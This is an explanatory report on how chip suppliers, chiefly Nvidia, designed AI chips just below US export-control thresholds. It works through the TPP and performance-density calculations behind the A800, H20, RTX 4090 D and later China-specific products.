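# How suppliers design products around export-control thresholds, and when they cooperate instead

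## What a control threshold is and how a supplier can respond to it

An export control is a law or regulation that limits what people may send to other countries. Governments use them mainly to keep weapons, and the goods and know-how that go into them, away from particular states and buyers. Many controls cover dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, such as radars, chemicals and computer chips.

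Many of these controls depend on a number. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among states that could supply missiles, sorts rockets and drones by how far they fly and how much they carry. Its guidelines, summarised in a US notice in the Federal Register (2021), set a strong presumption against exporting anything in the top category. A rocket with a range of 300 km or more but a payload capability below 500 kg belongs to a lower category, where officials have more freedom to approve exports. Range and payload are control parameters, the measurable properties on which a control depends. The 300 km and the 500 kg are thresholds, the values at which a duty or a ban begins.

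In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls on most dual-use goods. Its main instrument is the export licence, which the International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Controls* defines as a government document that permits a specific export transaction. Most American exports need no licence, but the exporter has to work out whether a given one does. This involves looking the product up on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code and, often, a set of technical parameters. A product that isn't on the list can still need a licence because of its destination, buyer or intended use, according to the International Trade Administration's *US Export Licenses Navigating Issues and Resources*.

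If the product needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, describes the next steps. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can each review the application and recommend that BIS approve it, deny it or return it without action. If they disagree, the case goes up through a dispute procedure, and BIS records the result.

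The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stresses in *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024) that a licence requirement is not a ban. From 2018 to 2023, BIS and its partner agencies ruled on 3,934 applications involving Chinese parties on the Entity List, a US blacklist of named foreign companies and people, and approved 2,641, about two thirds. That rate overstates the average export's chance of approval, because exporters mostly apply where the published policy gives them a decent chance, as BIS notes.

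The chance of getting a licence depends heavily on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", officials start from refusal, and the applicant has to provide enough justification and evidence to persuade them to approve the licence, according to officials cited in GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* (December 2024). Under case-by-case review, they start with no fixed answer. For AI chips bound for China, the presumption of denial was close to a ban in practice. In its analysis of the October 2023 chip rules, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expected that BIS would probably refuse a licence to sell China the H100, a leading AI chip from the American designer Nvidia.

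The effect of a threshold depends partly on how officials review licence applications for products above it, and they can change that policy without changing which products need a licence. In 2026 BIS moved a class of chips that includes Nvidia's H200 from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China, according to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The H200 still needs a licence. But Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, from November 2026, cites licensing data from a House committee showing that the government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. The companies may have received fewer, because exporters leave many licences partly unused.

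### Why rule-writers use numbers

With a numerical threshold, an engineer who has the data sheet can usually classify a product in an afternoon. The company can predict whether it will need a licence before it spends money on a design, and rivals get the same treatment. If a rule instead required a licence for "chips useful for military AI", nobody would know what it covered. A chip company would have to guess, or ask BIS about each product and wait, and different officials might give different answers to two companies with near-identical chips. The Wassenaar Arrangement (2018), a group of 42 states that coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods, includes the ability to write "a clear and objective specification" of an item among its criteria for listing it.

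The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also claims that clear lines based on technological capability are more durable and effective than relying only on judgements about particular buyers and individual licences. BIS wrote this while defending its own record to Congress, and the chip rules are a poor example of durability, since it had to rewrite the October 2022 thresholds a year later.

People can still disagree about how to apply a numerical threshold. GAO found that companies complained that two engineers could read the same part of the chip rules in completely different ways, and BIS later simplified the performance calculation in response. But a dispute about how to calculate a number is easier to settle than one about what "useful for military AI" means.

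A published threshold makes it easy for an honest exporter to classify a chip. The drawback is that the exporter's engineers can also use it to calculate exactly how much they would have to reduce the chip's capability to fall below it.

### What a supplier can do near the line

A supplier whose product is above or near a threshold has roughly five lawful responses, though some controls rule out at least one of them.

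1. Stop selling. Some chip companies halted exports until they understood the new rules, and some dropped customers that they thought might worry BIS.
2. Apply for a licence. This keeps the product intact but costs time, and under a presumption of denial it will usually fail.
3. Design below the line. The supplier alters the product, or designs a new one, so that it falls outside the control. This is compliance engineering.
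4. Declare and accept inspection. The supplier reports what it makes, uses or trades, and lets inspectors check.
5. Screen customers jointly with rivals. Competing suppliers agree on common checks, so that a customer whom one company turns away cannot just go to the next.

The evidence that chip firms took the first three responses comes largely from GAO, which analysed 145 public comments on the rules and interviewed four chip-industry companies, one outside lawyer and two trade associations. This evidence shows that each response happened, but not how common each was. On redesign, BIS and a trade association both told GAO that companies had built new chips in response to the rules, and BIS described the performance cuts as slight.

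A company can combine several of these responses or take them in turn. Nvidia has designed chips below the threshold and has also applied for licences to sell the H200. It has also built software that can indicate which country a chip is operating in, which could be used for the fourth response. Nvidia offers this software to customers as an option, Reuters reports, and has opposed a bill that would require location checks and reports of diverted chips.

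Compliance engineering is easy to confuse with smuggling, but the two need different remedies. In November 2022 Nvidia confirmed that it was selling a new chip in China, the A800, in place of its A100, which the new US rules covered. The A800 exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the A100, and the rules applied from 600 up (Lee, 2022, *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*). The A800 was a cut-down chip, a version of an existing chip with one or more properties reduced to fall below a threshold. Chinese server makers advertised it on their websites, and Nvidia said openly that it met the government's test and could not be reprogrammed to exceed the limit. The company broke no rule, and CSET describes such chips as legally developed.

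Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, he and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips without the required licences, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going. Investigators and prosecutors can act against smuggling like Hsu's, but only a change to the rule would restrict exports of the A800.

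### What an AI chip does

How much worse a cut-down chip is than the original depends on which property the designer cut and what the buyer wants the chip for.

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is, in the end, a very long list of numbers called weights. Running the model means multiplying those weights by other numbers that stand for the text, and adding up the results, an enormous number of times. AI chips do many of these multiplications at once. Three of their properties matter most here:

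- Computing speed is how many arithmetical operations the chip can do each second.
- Memory bandwidth is how much data the chip can move to and from its own memory each second.
- Interconnect bandwidth is how much data the chip can exchange with other chips each second. This is what Nvidia cut in the A800.

Training is the stage at which developers set a model's weights. The model predicts the next word of a text, software measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it, and this repeats over a vast amount of text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per word. For example, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion words would need about 6.3 million billion billion operations. A single chip doing 300 trillion operations a second would take more than 600 years. Eight thousand such chips would take about a month if none ever sat idle.

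Chips training a model have to wait for one another, because each works on its own share of the job and they must combine their results before the next round can start. Training therefore depends on computing speed and, across thousands of chips, on interconnect bandwidth. Memory bandwidth matters less, because a chip can fetch a weight once and apply it to thousands of words before fetching the next.

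Sources disagree about how much the slower links hurt performance in practice. Wayne Lam, an industry analyst who looked at the A800's specifications for Lee, called them a clear downgrade for a data centre that uses thousands of chips together. BIS came to believe, according to CSET, that chips designed this way could be nearly as capable for training, and it dropped interconnect bandwidth from its criteria in 2023.

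Inference is the use of a finished model, for instance to answer a question. The weights no longer change, but the model writes its answer one word at a time, and the chip has to read all the weights for each word. If each of the 70 billion weights takes up one byte, the chip reads 70 gigabytes per word, which takes 35 milliseconds with memory that delivers 2,000 gigabytes a second. The arithmetic for the same word, at two operations per weight, takes our 300-trillion-operation chip about half a millisecond. The arithmetic units are therefore idle most of the time while data arrive, so a buyer gains far more from faster memory than from faster arithmetic.

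This is the extreme case of one user and one chip. Computing speed matters more when an operator serves many users together, because each pass through the weights can then serve all of them. It also matters more while the model is processing a long prompt. Interconnect bandwidth matters for inference when a model is too big for one chip's memory, though inference then typically uses far fewer chips than training does.

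None of these numbers alone measures how good a chip is. A limit on interconnect bandwidth mainly affects training. A limit on computing speed also affects training, but a chip with fast memory can still be very useful for inference under such a limit.

### Two controls that suppliers worked with

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons, but some of their ingredients are ordinary industrial chemicals. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes and is also one step away from mustard gas, so a terrorist group or a government building a secret arsenal might want it. Firms that make or use the listed chemicals above set quantities have to file declarations of their production, use or trade with their own government, which passes the information to an international inspecting body in The Hague. Inspectors may visit the plant. These quantities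 are thresholds too, but crossing one often means paperwork and a possible visit, and the firm can go on making its product.

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order. A customer sends in a sequence, the string of letters that describes a stretch of DNA, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Researchers use this DNA to develop vaccines and enzymes, among many other things, but someone malicious could try to order the genetic material of a dangerous virus in pieces. Many of the larger companies have voluntarily agreed to a shared screening protocol, under which they check both the sequence and the customer before making anything. They pay for the screening themselves and sometimes turn away paying customers because of it.

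The chip, chemical and gene-synthesis industries all sell products with large legitimate markets and a few dangerous uses, and the suppliers know these products better than officials do. Chip designers used that knowledge to keep their products below the control threshold, while chemical firms and gene-synthesis companies used much of theirs to help the controls work. Why do suppliers design around some controls and support others?

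## Calculating whether a chip is controlled

An AI chip needs a licence for China if it fits the description in 3A090, the entry on the Commerce Control List for advanced computing chips. Since October 2023 that description has used two control parameters: total processing performance (TPP), which measures how much arithmetic the chip can do, and performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon. Both can be calculated from a data sheet and a die size, but a few details in the definitions are easy to get wrong.

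### Total processing performance

The October 2023 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) gives this formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can do each second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula includes a 2 because data sheets usually count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. The speed on a data sheet, in TOPS or teraFLOPS (both mean trillions of operations per second), therefore already includes the 2. TPP is that speed times the bit length, and doubling the speed again gives a TPP twice as high as it should be.

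Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number it multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise, but the chip can multiply more of them in the same time. In the rule's example, 300 teraFLOPS at 16 bits and 600 TOPS at 8 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. Many chips double their speed when the bit length halves, so their TPP stays the same.

If the formats give different results, the highest result counts. For example, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), the B300, the flagship of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8 bits, so its TPP is one and a half times as high at 4 bits.

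The original rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022) based a chip's score on the highest bit length of any input or output of the operation. This was ambiguous for Nvidia's chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that their tensor cores, which do most of the AI arithmetic, can multiply 16-bit numbers and add the results into a 32-bit total. Under a literal reading, this could be counted as a 32-bit operation, doubling the chip's score. But an example in the same rule counts 300 teraFLOPS "at 16 bits" as 4,800, which supports using 16 bits. The 2023 rule uses only the inputs to the multiplication, so the bit length is now 16.

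Sparsity is the other common source of error. Many of the numbers in an AI model can be zero, and recent Nvidia chips can skip some of the unnecessary multiplications if at least two in every group of four numbers are zero. This can double their theoretical speed. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists about 1,979 teraFLOPS at 16 bits, but Nvidia states in a footnote that this assumes sparsity. The 2022 and 2023 rules both use the "dense" speed, which excludes the gain from sparsity and is half as high for the H100, at 989.5 teraFLOPS.

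TPP is also a theoretical peak. The rule uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure, regardless of how fast the chip runs real models.

### Performance density

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

A die is a single piece of silicon with circuits on it. The applicable die area, in square millimetres, includes the full area of any logic die (one that does calculations rather than storing data) whose manufacturing process uses non-planar transistors. These transistors stand up from the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat in it, and practically all leading AI chips have them. The stacks of memory beside the processor don't count. A logic die counts at its full size even if the manufacturer has switched off some of its circuits.

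Some products have several dies in one package. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia moved to this approach with Blackwell, partly because its dies were approaching the largest size that chip factories can make. For these products, the engineer adds up the TPP of all the processing units and the area of all the logic dies. Two identical dies together have twice the TPP of one die but the same density. A company therefore can't get a fast chip under the TPP thresholds by splitting it into two dies in one package.

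### The tests since 2022

| Date | What the test covers | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Processing performance of 4,800 or more, and interconnect bandwidth of 600 GB/s or more | Licence needed for China |
| October 2023, 3A090.a | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more | Licence needed for China and certain other countries |
| October 2023, 3A090.b | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Licence needed for the same countries, but data-centre chips may qualify for an exception |
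| April 2025 (letters) | The H20, and chips with its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination; no official figure | Licence needed for China and certain other countries |
| January 2026 | TPP below 21,000, and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | Licence still needed, but case-by-case review for exports from the US to China and Macau |

Under the 2022 test, a chip needed a licence only if it met two conditions, so a designer could avoid the requirement by keeping the chip below either threshold. The interconnect figure was the total for all the chip's inputs and outputs, in both directions, excluding connections to memory. The test also covered chips that were "programmable to have" 600 GB/s, so it mattered that customers could not reprogram the A800 to go faster.

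The two paragraphs of the 2023 test overlap, and it takes some work to see what they leave out. For a chip meant for data centres, they amount to this:

- TPP below 1,600: no licence under 3A090, whatever the density.
- TPP from 1,600 to below 2,400: no licence if the density is below 3.2.
- TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800: no licence if the density is below 1.6.
- TPP of 4,800 or more: licence needed, whatever the density.

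A note to 3A090 excludes chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres if their TPP is below 4,800. A gaming card with a TPP of 4,000 and a density of 6 would need no licence under this entry, while a data-centre card with the same numbers would fall under 3A090.a. A gaming card with a TPP of 4,800 or more also falls under 3A090.a, but it may qualify for BIS's Notified Advanced Computing licence exception. Data-centre chips may qualify for that exception only if they fall under 3A090.b.

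A chip outside 3A090 can still be on the control list. A lower entry, 3A991.p, starts at 8 TOPS or 150 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth, so it covers every chip in this section. Its anti-terrorism controls apply to a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea, but not to ordinary sales to China.

On April 9, 2025, the government extended the controls by letter. It told Nvidia that the company would need a licence to export the H20 to China, along with any other chips "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", as Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a stock-market filing. In this kind of letter, called an is-informed letter, BIS tells a named company that a product needs a licence without first publishing a rule.

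The filing does not give a number for the limit. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the new restrictions capped memory bandwidth at 1.7 to 1.8 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the H20, according to The Express Tribune (2025). That estimate is hard to reconcile with the filing, because a chip could have twice the estimated limit and still fall short of the H20. The word "combination" might explain the difference, if the letter also limits the sum of memory and interconnect bandwidth. A designer trying to avoid the letter's restrictions would be unwise to rely on either reading.

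Unlike the earlier tests, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets a ceiling with two limits, one of them on memory bandwidth. Chips below both limits get case-by-case review if the exporter meets a list of other conditions. Memory bandwidth here means all the traffic between the chip and its working memory (DRAM), whether that memory is in the same package or elsewhere on the board. Applicants must also report interconnect bandwidth, but neither it nor die size affects whether a chip is below the limits.

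The 2023 thresholds still seem to apply. In December 2025 the Institute for Progress wrote that the H100 and H200 exceeded the current TPP threshold by almost ten times, which is right for a threshold of 1,600 but far too high for one of 4,800. The January 2026 rule amended the regulations on licence review and applications but did not change the control list. BIS can change these numbers without asking for comments first, so anyone classifying a chip should still check the current text of both the regulations and the control list.

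### Working the sums

Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 teraFLOPS at 16 bits without sparsity, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its die measures 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of 4,992 / 826 = 6.04. The A800 has the same die and speed, and therefore the same TPP and density.

Under the 2022 test, the A100 exceeded the performance threshold by 4 per cent. It also exceeded the interconnect threshold of 600 GB/s, because its links to other AI chips ran at 600 GB/s and its ordinary connection to the rest of the server added about 64, for a total of about 664. The A800's links ran at 400 GB/s, so its total was about 464, well below the threshold. The 2023 test no longer counts the interconnect, and both chips fall under 3A090.a.

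The same steps give the results for four more Nvidia chips. TPP uses the dense 16-bit speed throughout.

| Chip | Speed (teraFLOPS) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | Licence | Licence (3A090.a) |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | No licence | Licence (3A090.a) |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.45 | Licence | Licence (3A090.a) |
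| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 | No licence | No licence |
| L20 | 119.5 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.14 | No licence | No licence |
| L2 | 96.5 | 1,544 | 295 | 5.23 | No licence | No licence |

The figures for the A100 and H100 come from Nvidia. Those for the H20, L20 and L2, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, come from the trade press, so they warrant a little more caution.

Estimates by Del Sozzo and colleagues give some indirect support for the H20's figure. They estimate that the gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips was 23.6 times before the 2026 policy change and 3.54 times after it. The first number is 6.7 times the second. In the table, the H200's TPP, which is the same as the H100's, is also 6.7 times the H20's. The most likely explanation is that Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the same two chips and used the same figures.

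The three China chips clear different lines, some of them narrowly:

- **H20.** Its TPP is 32 below 2,400, a margin of 1.3 per cent. It needs to be below that line, because from 2,400 up its density would have to be under 1.6. Between 1,600 and 2,400 the limit on density is 3.2, and the H20 is 0.29 below it, or 9 per cent.
- **L20.** It has plenty of room on TPP, at 488 below 2,400. Its density is only 0.06 below 3.2, a margin of about 2 per cent.
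- **L2.** Its TPP is 56 below 1,600, or 3.5 per cent. This is the only line that helps it. At a density of 5.23 it would have needed a licence as soon as its TPP reached 1,600.

The L20 is close enough to the density threshold that the way its die is measured matters. At a TPP of 1,912, the density reaches 3.2 if the die area is 597.5 square millimetres, about 11 less than the L20's. The rule requires using the highest speed in the manufacturer's literature, but for area it specifies only the unit, square millimetres, and which dies to include.

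### Why a larger die helps

Density has TPP on top and area underneath, so a chip can lower its density by doing less arithmetic or by taking up more silicon. Suppose that Nvidia had built a chip with exactly the H20's speed on a smaller die:

| Die area (mm²) | TPP | Density | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 814 (the actual H20) | 2,368 | 2.91 | No licence |
| 740 | 2,368 | 3.20 | Licence (3A090.b) |
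| 609 (the L20's die) | 2,368 | 3.89 | Licence (3A090.b) |
| 400 | 2,368 | 5.92 | Licence (3A090.a) |

All four chips would do the same amount of arithmetic per second. The smaller ones need a licence, and they would probably be cheaper to make because more of them fit on each silicon wafer. The H20 passes because it uses the large die of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but runs at about 15 per cent of the H100's speed.

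The thresholds also limit the TPP of any ordinary single-die data-centre chip exported without a licence. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 must have a density below 1.6, which requires a die larger than 1,500 square millimetres. Standard chipmaking equipment can print a die of at most about 858 square millimetres. A single-die chip must therefore stay below 2,400, and one close to that limit needs a die of about 750 square millimetres or more. The H20, at 2,368, has almost 99 per cent of the TPP that the rule allows such a chip.

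In theory, a package with several dies can have a higher TPP without reaching the density threshold. Two dies of the H20's size have a combined area of 1,628 square millimetres, which allows a TPP of up to 2,604 at a density below 1.6. Four have an area of 3,256 square millimetres and could go up to just under 4,800, the TPP threshold that applies regardless of density. That would be twice the H20's TPP without a licence under 3A090, but the company would be paying for four very large dies and running each at about half the H20's speed. It would also have to stay below the limits in the 2025 letters.

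### Which chips fit under the 2026 ceiling

The H200 has the same logic die as the H100 but larger and faster memory. Its TPP and density are therefore the same, so the two chips get the same result under the 2023 test even though the H200 is better at inference. The 2026 ceiling does cover memory bandwidth, and the H200 is well within it. *BIS Reverses Course*, a post by the data-centre hardware installer Introl, lists the H200's bandwidth as 4.8 terabytes per second.

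The MI325X, a competing chip from AMD, is much closer to the limit. Introl gives its speed as 1,300 teraFLOPS, for a TPP of 20,800, but that speed looks rounded. AMD specifies 1,307.4 teraFLOPS, which gives a TPP of 20,918.

| Chip | TPP | Room below 21,000 | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Room below 6,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 5,168 (25%) | 4,800 | 1,700 (26%) |
| MI325X | 20,918 | 82 (0.4%) | 6,000 | 500 (8%) |

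The margin is only 0.4 per cent, so it is worth checking whether rounding affects the result. A TPP of 21,000 corresponds to 1,312.5 teraFLOPS at 16 bits, and both published figures for the MI325X are below that.

BIS names the H200 and the MI325X in the rule as examples of qualifying chips. Both were already on sale when BIS set the ceiling, so neither Nvidia nor AMD had to change its chip to qualify. A ceiling of 20,000 would have excluded the MI325X, and one of 15,000 would have excluded both.

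## Designing a product to fall below the line

Nvidia and AMD did not have to redesign anything for the 2026 ceiling, but Nvidia did modify products to fall below the earlier thresholds. Between 2022 and 2025, it released at least nine such products for China: the A800, H800, H20, L20 and L2 for data centres, the RTX 4090 D, RTX 5090 D and RTX 5090 D V2 for gamers, and the RTX Pro 6000D, a professional graphics card. Each uses a processor that Nvidia was already making for other markets, with some part switched off, slowed down or left out.

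A designer trying to keep a product below the threshold loses least by cutting a property that the rule counts and customers can mostly do without. If customers value a property that the rule ignores, the designer keeps it and may even improve it.

### Slower links: the A800 and H800

Under the 2022 test, Nvidia only had to get below one of the two thresholds, and it chose the one for interconnect bandwidth. The A100 has twelve links to other chips, each carrying 50 GB/s, for a total of 600 GB/s. The A800's 400 GB/s corresponds to eight links. Nvidia kept the A100's arithmetic speed and memory.

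Nvidia probably cut the links rather than slow the arithmetic because the 2022 processing formula was ambiguous, while nobody disputed how to count the links. Under the milder reading, the A100 was only 4 per cent over the processing threshold, so a slightly slower chip could have kept all twelve links. But under the literal reading its score was twice as high, so slowing it slightly would have been safe only if BIS agreed with the milder reading. Cutting the links also worked for the H100, which was more than three times over the processing threshold. This explanation is an inference from these figures, not Nvidia's own account.

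Nvidia cut more bandwidth than it had to. Ten links would have carried 500 GB/s, and the ordinary connection to the server adds about 64 GB/s, for a total of about 564 GB/s, still under the 600 GB/s threshold.

Nvidia next made the H800, a version of the H100 for China. It reduced the speed of the chip's links from 900 GB/s to 400 and also cut its 64-bit arithmetic, as Del Sozzo and colleagues note. Server makers list the H800's 64-bit speed as 1 teraFLOPS, compared with 34 for the H100. Scientists use 64-bit numbers for physical simulations, including simulations of weapons, but AI developers have almost no use for them. Cutting the 64-bit speed did not change the H800's score under the 2022 test, because the H100 gets its highest score from shorter numbers. Nvidia may have made the cut to reassure officials.

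Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the two chips as otherwise basically identical to the originals. The redesign therefore cost Nvidia little, because it needed no new die, memory or packaging. Nvidia could also, in principle, use dies with a few faulty links that it would otherwise have had to scrap.

### Making the cut permanent

Nvidia said in November 2022 that the A800 met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", which matches the rule's phrase "programmable to have". An ordinary A100 sold with a driver that used only eight of its twelve links would still have needed a licence, because another driver could have turned the other four back on. Nvidia was claiming that no software change could take an A800 over the threshold, but its statement did not explain how the company had prevented this.

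A standard way for chipmakers to bring a chip below an export-control threshold is to disable parts of it using tiny electrical fuses built into the die. After testing each chip, the factory burns out some of the fuses with a pulse of current. When the chip starts up, its circuits read the pattern of fuses and leave the corresponding parts switched off. A customer can't repair a burnt fuse inside a finished chip. Manufacturers use the same method to sell partly defective chips as cheaper models, so a cut-down chip for China fits easily into normal production.

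Limits that depend on software are weaker. In 2021 Nvidia halved the cryptocurrency mining speed of its RTX 3060 gaming card to deter miners, using checks between the driver, the card's firmware and the chip. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a developer driver without the limit, and in 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced software that restored full speed on most cards with this kind of limiter.

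A designer can also leave parts off the circuit board. Buyers can't undo this with software, but they may be able to solder on the missing parts. Chinese workshops have moved the processors of RTX 4090 cards onto new boards with twice as much memory. This doesn't cross any threshold in 3A090, which doesn't limit how much memory a chip has. But rule-writers who rely on a missing component should consider how hard it would be for buyers to add it.

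### Less arithmetic on the same silicon: the H20

After BIS dropped interconnect bandwidth from the test in October 2023, Nvidia reduced computing performance and restored the interconnect bandwidth, reversing its approach with the A800.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (teraFLOPS) | 989.5 | 148 |
| Active computing units | 132 | 78 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,350 | 4,000 |
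| Links to other chips (GB/s) | 900 | 900 |

Trade-press figures suggest that Nvidia both disabled some of the H20's computing units and slowed the matrix arithmetic within the 78 that remained. At the H100's full speed, those 78 units would deliver about 585 teraFLOPS, but the H20 delivers a quarter of that.

The H20 has more and faster memory than the standard H100. In 2023 no export-control threshold applied to memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could use it to make up for some of the chip's reduced computing speed, at least for inference.

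The H20 cost Nvidia more than the A800 had. Each H20 uses as much silicon as an H100, along with scarce high-speed memory and advanced packaging, but does only 15 per cent as much arithmetic. In early 2024, distributors in China quoted roughly $12,000 to $15,000 for it, about half the typical price of an H100 elsewhere. Making a product for one market was also risky. After BIS's letter of April 2025 required a licence for the H20, Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for stock it couldn't sell and supplies it had committed to buy.

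### A different kind of memory: the RTX Pro 6000D

BIS's April 2025 letter to Nvidia limited the bandwidth that had made the H20 attractive. BIS did not publish the limits, but the Financial Times reported that month that Intel had told its Chinese customers its chips would need a licence if they had memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more, input and output bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s or more, or a total of 1,700 GB/s or more. If Nvidia's letter used the same numbers, the limit on the total explains the word "combination" in Nvidia's filing. It may also explain why Jefferies' estimate for memory bandwidth was higher, at 1.7 to 1.8 terabytes per second.

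Nvidia responded with the RTX Pro 6000D, which uses a different kind of memory from the H20. The H20 has high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed right beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of wires. The 6000D has GDDR7, the memory used in gaming cards, whose chips sit separately on the circuit board. Each GDDR7 chip has far fewer wires, so the total bandwidth is lower even though each wire is faster. In August 2025, Reuters put the 6000D's bandwidth at 1,398 GB/s, about a third of the H20's.

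The separate US control on HBM didn't force this change. It covers memory stacks with a bandwidth of more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre, but not HBM already packaged with a processor, as Del Sozzo and colleagues explain. A processor with few enough or slow enough HBM stacks could in principle have stayed below 1,400 GB/s, but the buyer would have paid for expensive memory and got little of its benefit.

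Nvidia kept a large memory (84 GB) and the current Blackwell generation of processor, but gave up the fast direct links between chips. The card was probably much cheaper to make than the H20, since it needs neither HBM nor the associated advanced packaging. Before the launch, the press reported an expected price of $6,500 to $8,000. Nvidia described the card as suitable for simulating factories and warehouses, and said that it fully complied with the rules. The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* cites one source as saying that Nvidia has since discontinued it.

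### Gaming cards and the data-centre exclusion

Nvidia told investors that the 2023 rule also covered the RTX 4090, a gaming card that was then its fastest consumer product. The card's TPP is about 5,285, and the exclusion for chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres applies only below 4,800.

Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090 D, which has 14,592 CUDA cores (small arithmetic units), compared with 16,384 in the original. It also has 11 per cent fewer matrix units, the same proportional cut. This brings its TPP to about 4,707, or 2 per cent below the line. Nvidia kept the same memory and the same price in China, 12,999 yuan, and said the card was about 5 per cent slower in demanding games. The redesign was cheap because Nvidia could also use dies with more defects.

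Nvidia also said that owners could overclock the 4090 D, or run it faster than specified, as they can with other gaming cards. A clock speed 2 per cent higher would take it past a TPP of 4,800. But TPP depends on the highest speed the manufacturer claims, so overclocking doesn't change the card's score.

Nvidia got the next generation below the line without removing any cores. The RTX 5090 D has the same 21,760 cores and the same memory as the RTX 5090. Nvidia reduced only the speed of the matrix arithmetic that AI models use, advertising 2,375 trillion operations per second, compared with 3,352 for the RTX 5090. Both figures are for 4-bit numbers with sparsity, and the dense speed is half as high, so the TPP is 2,375 / 2 × 4 = 4,750 for the 5090 D and 6,704 for the original. This puts the 5090 D 1 per cent below the line, and a gamer would hardly notice the difference between the two cards.

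Nvidia's 5090 D had a memory bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s, well above the reported limit in the 2025 letters. In August 2025 Nvidia replaced it with the 5090 D V2, which has 24 GB of memory instead of 32 GB and a bandwidth of 1,344 GB/s. The number of cores and the matrix speed stayed the same.

These cards depend on the exclusion. The 4090 D and the L20 use the same die design, but the 4090 D's TPP is nearly two and a half times as high because the density limits don't apply to it. A buyer who can use gaming cards in a data centre therefore gets much more computing power from the same die design.

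BIS had a reason to separate the gaming and data-centre markets. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes the data-centre criterion as an attempt to reach chips designed for networking in large systems. Gaming cards usually lack fast links to one another, and banning them would affect a large market of gamers. Nvidia's licence for its gaming drivers has also prohibited most data-centre use since 2017, long before the chip rules. But a company can comply with "neither designed nor marketed" partly through a product's name and brochure. Although it has to be honest about the design, many of the features that make a card good for graphics are also useful for AI.

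### The RTX Pro 5500

In September 2026 Nvidia put the RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Workstation Edition on its website. According to Lilly (2026), Nvidia apparently issued no press release, but the product page lists 21,760 CUDA cores, 84 GB of GDDR7 memory, a power limit of 600 watts and a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s. That bandwidth is 2 GB/s, or about 0.14 per cent, below the reported limit of 1,400 GB/s.

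Tom's Hardware's *Gaming takes a backseat as Nvidia overhauls the RTX 5090* identifies the processor as the one in the RTX 5090, with the same number of computing units enabled. The amount of memory is the same as in the RTX Pro 6000D. The article lists the 6000D's bandwidth as 1,400 GB/s, which looks rounded. If that figure were exact, the card would be at the reported limit rather than below it.

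The memory bandwidth is the width of the connection in bits multiplied by the speed of each wire, and reports disagree about both. Lilly notes that PNY, one of Nvidia's hardware partners, gives the width as 416 bits, but suspects this is a typo for 448. TechRadar's *Nvidia built a 600 W workstation monster with 84 GB of memory* also gives 416 bits, with a speed of roughly 27 gigabits per second. Together these give 1,404 GB/s, which would be over the limit, so at least one of them is rounded or wrong.

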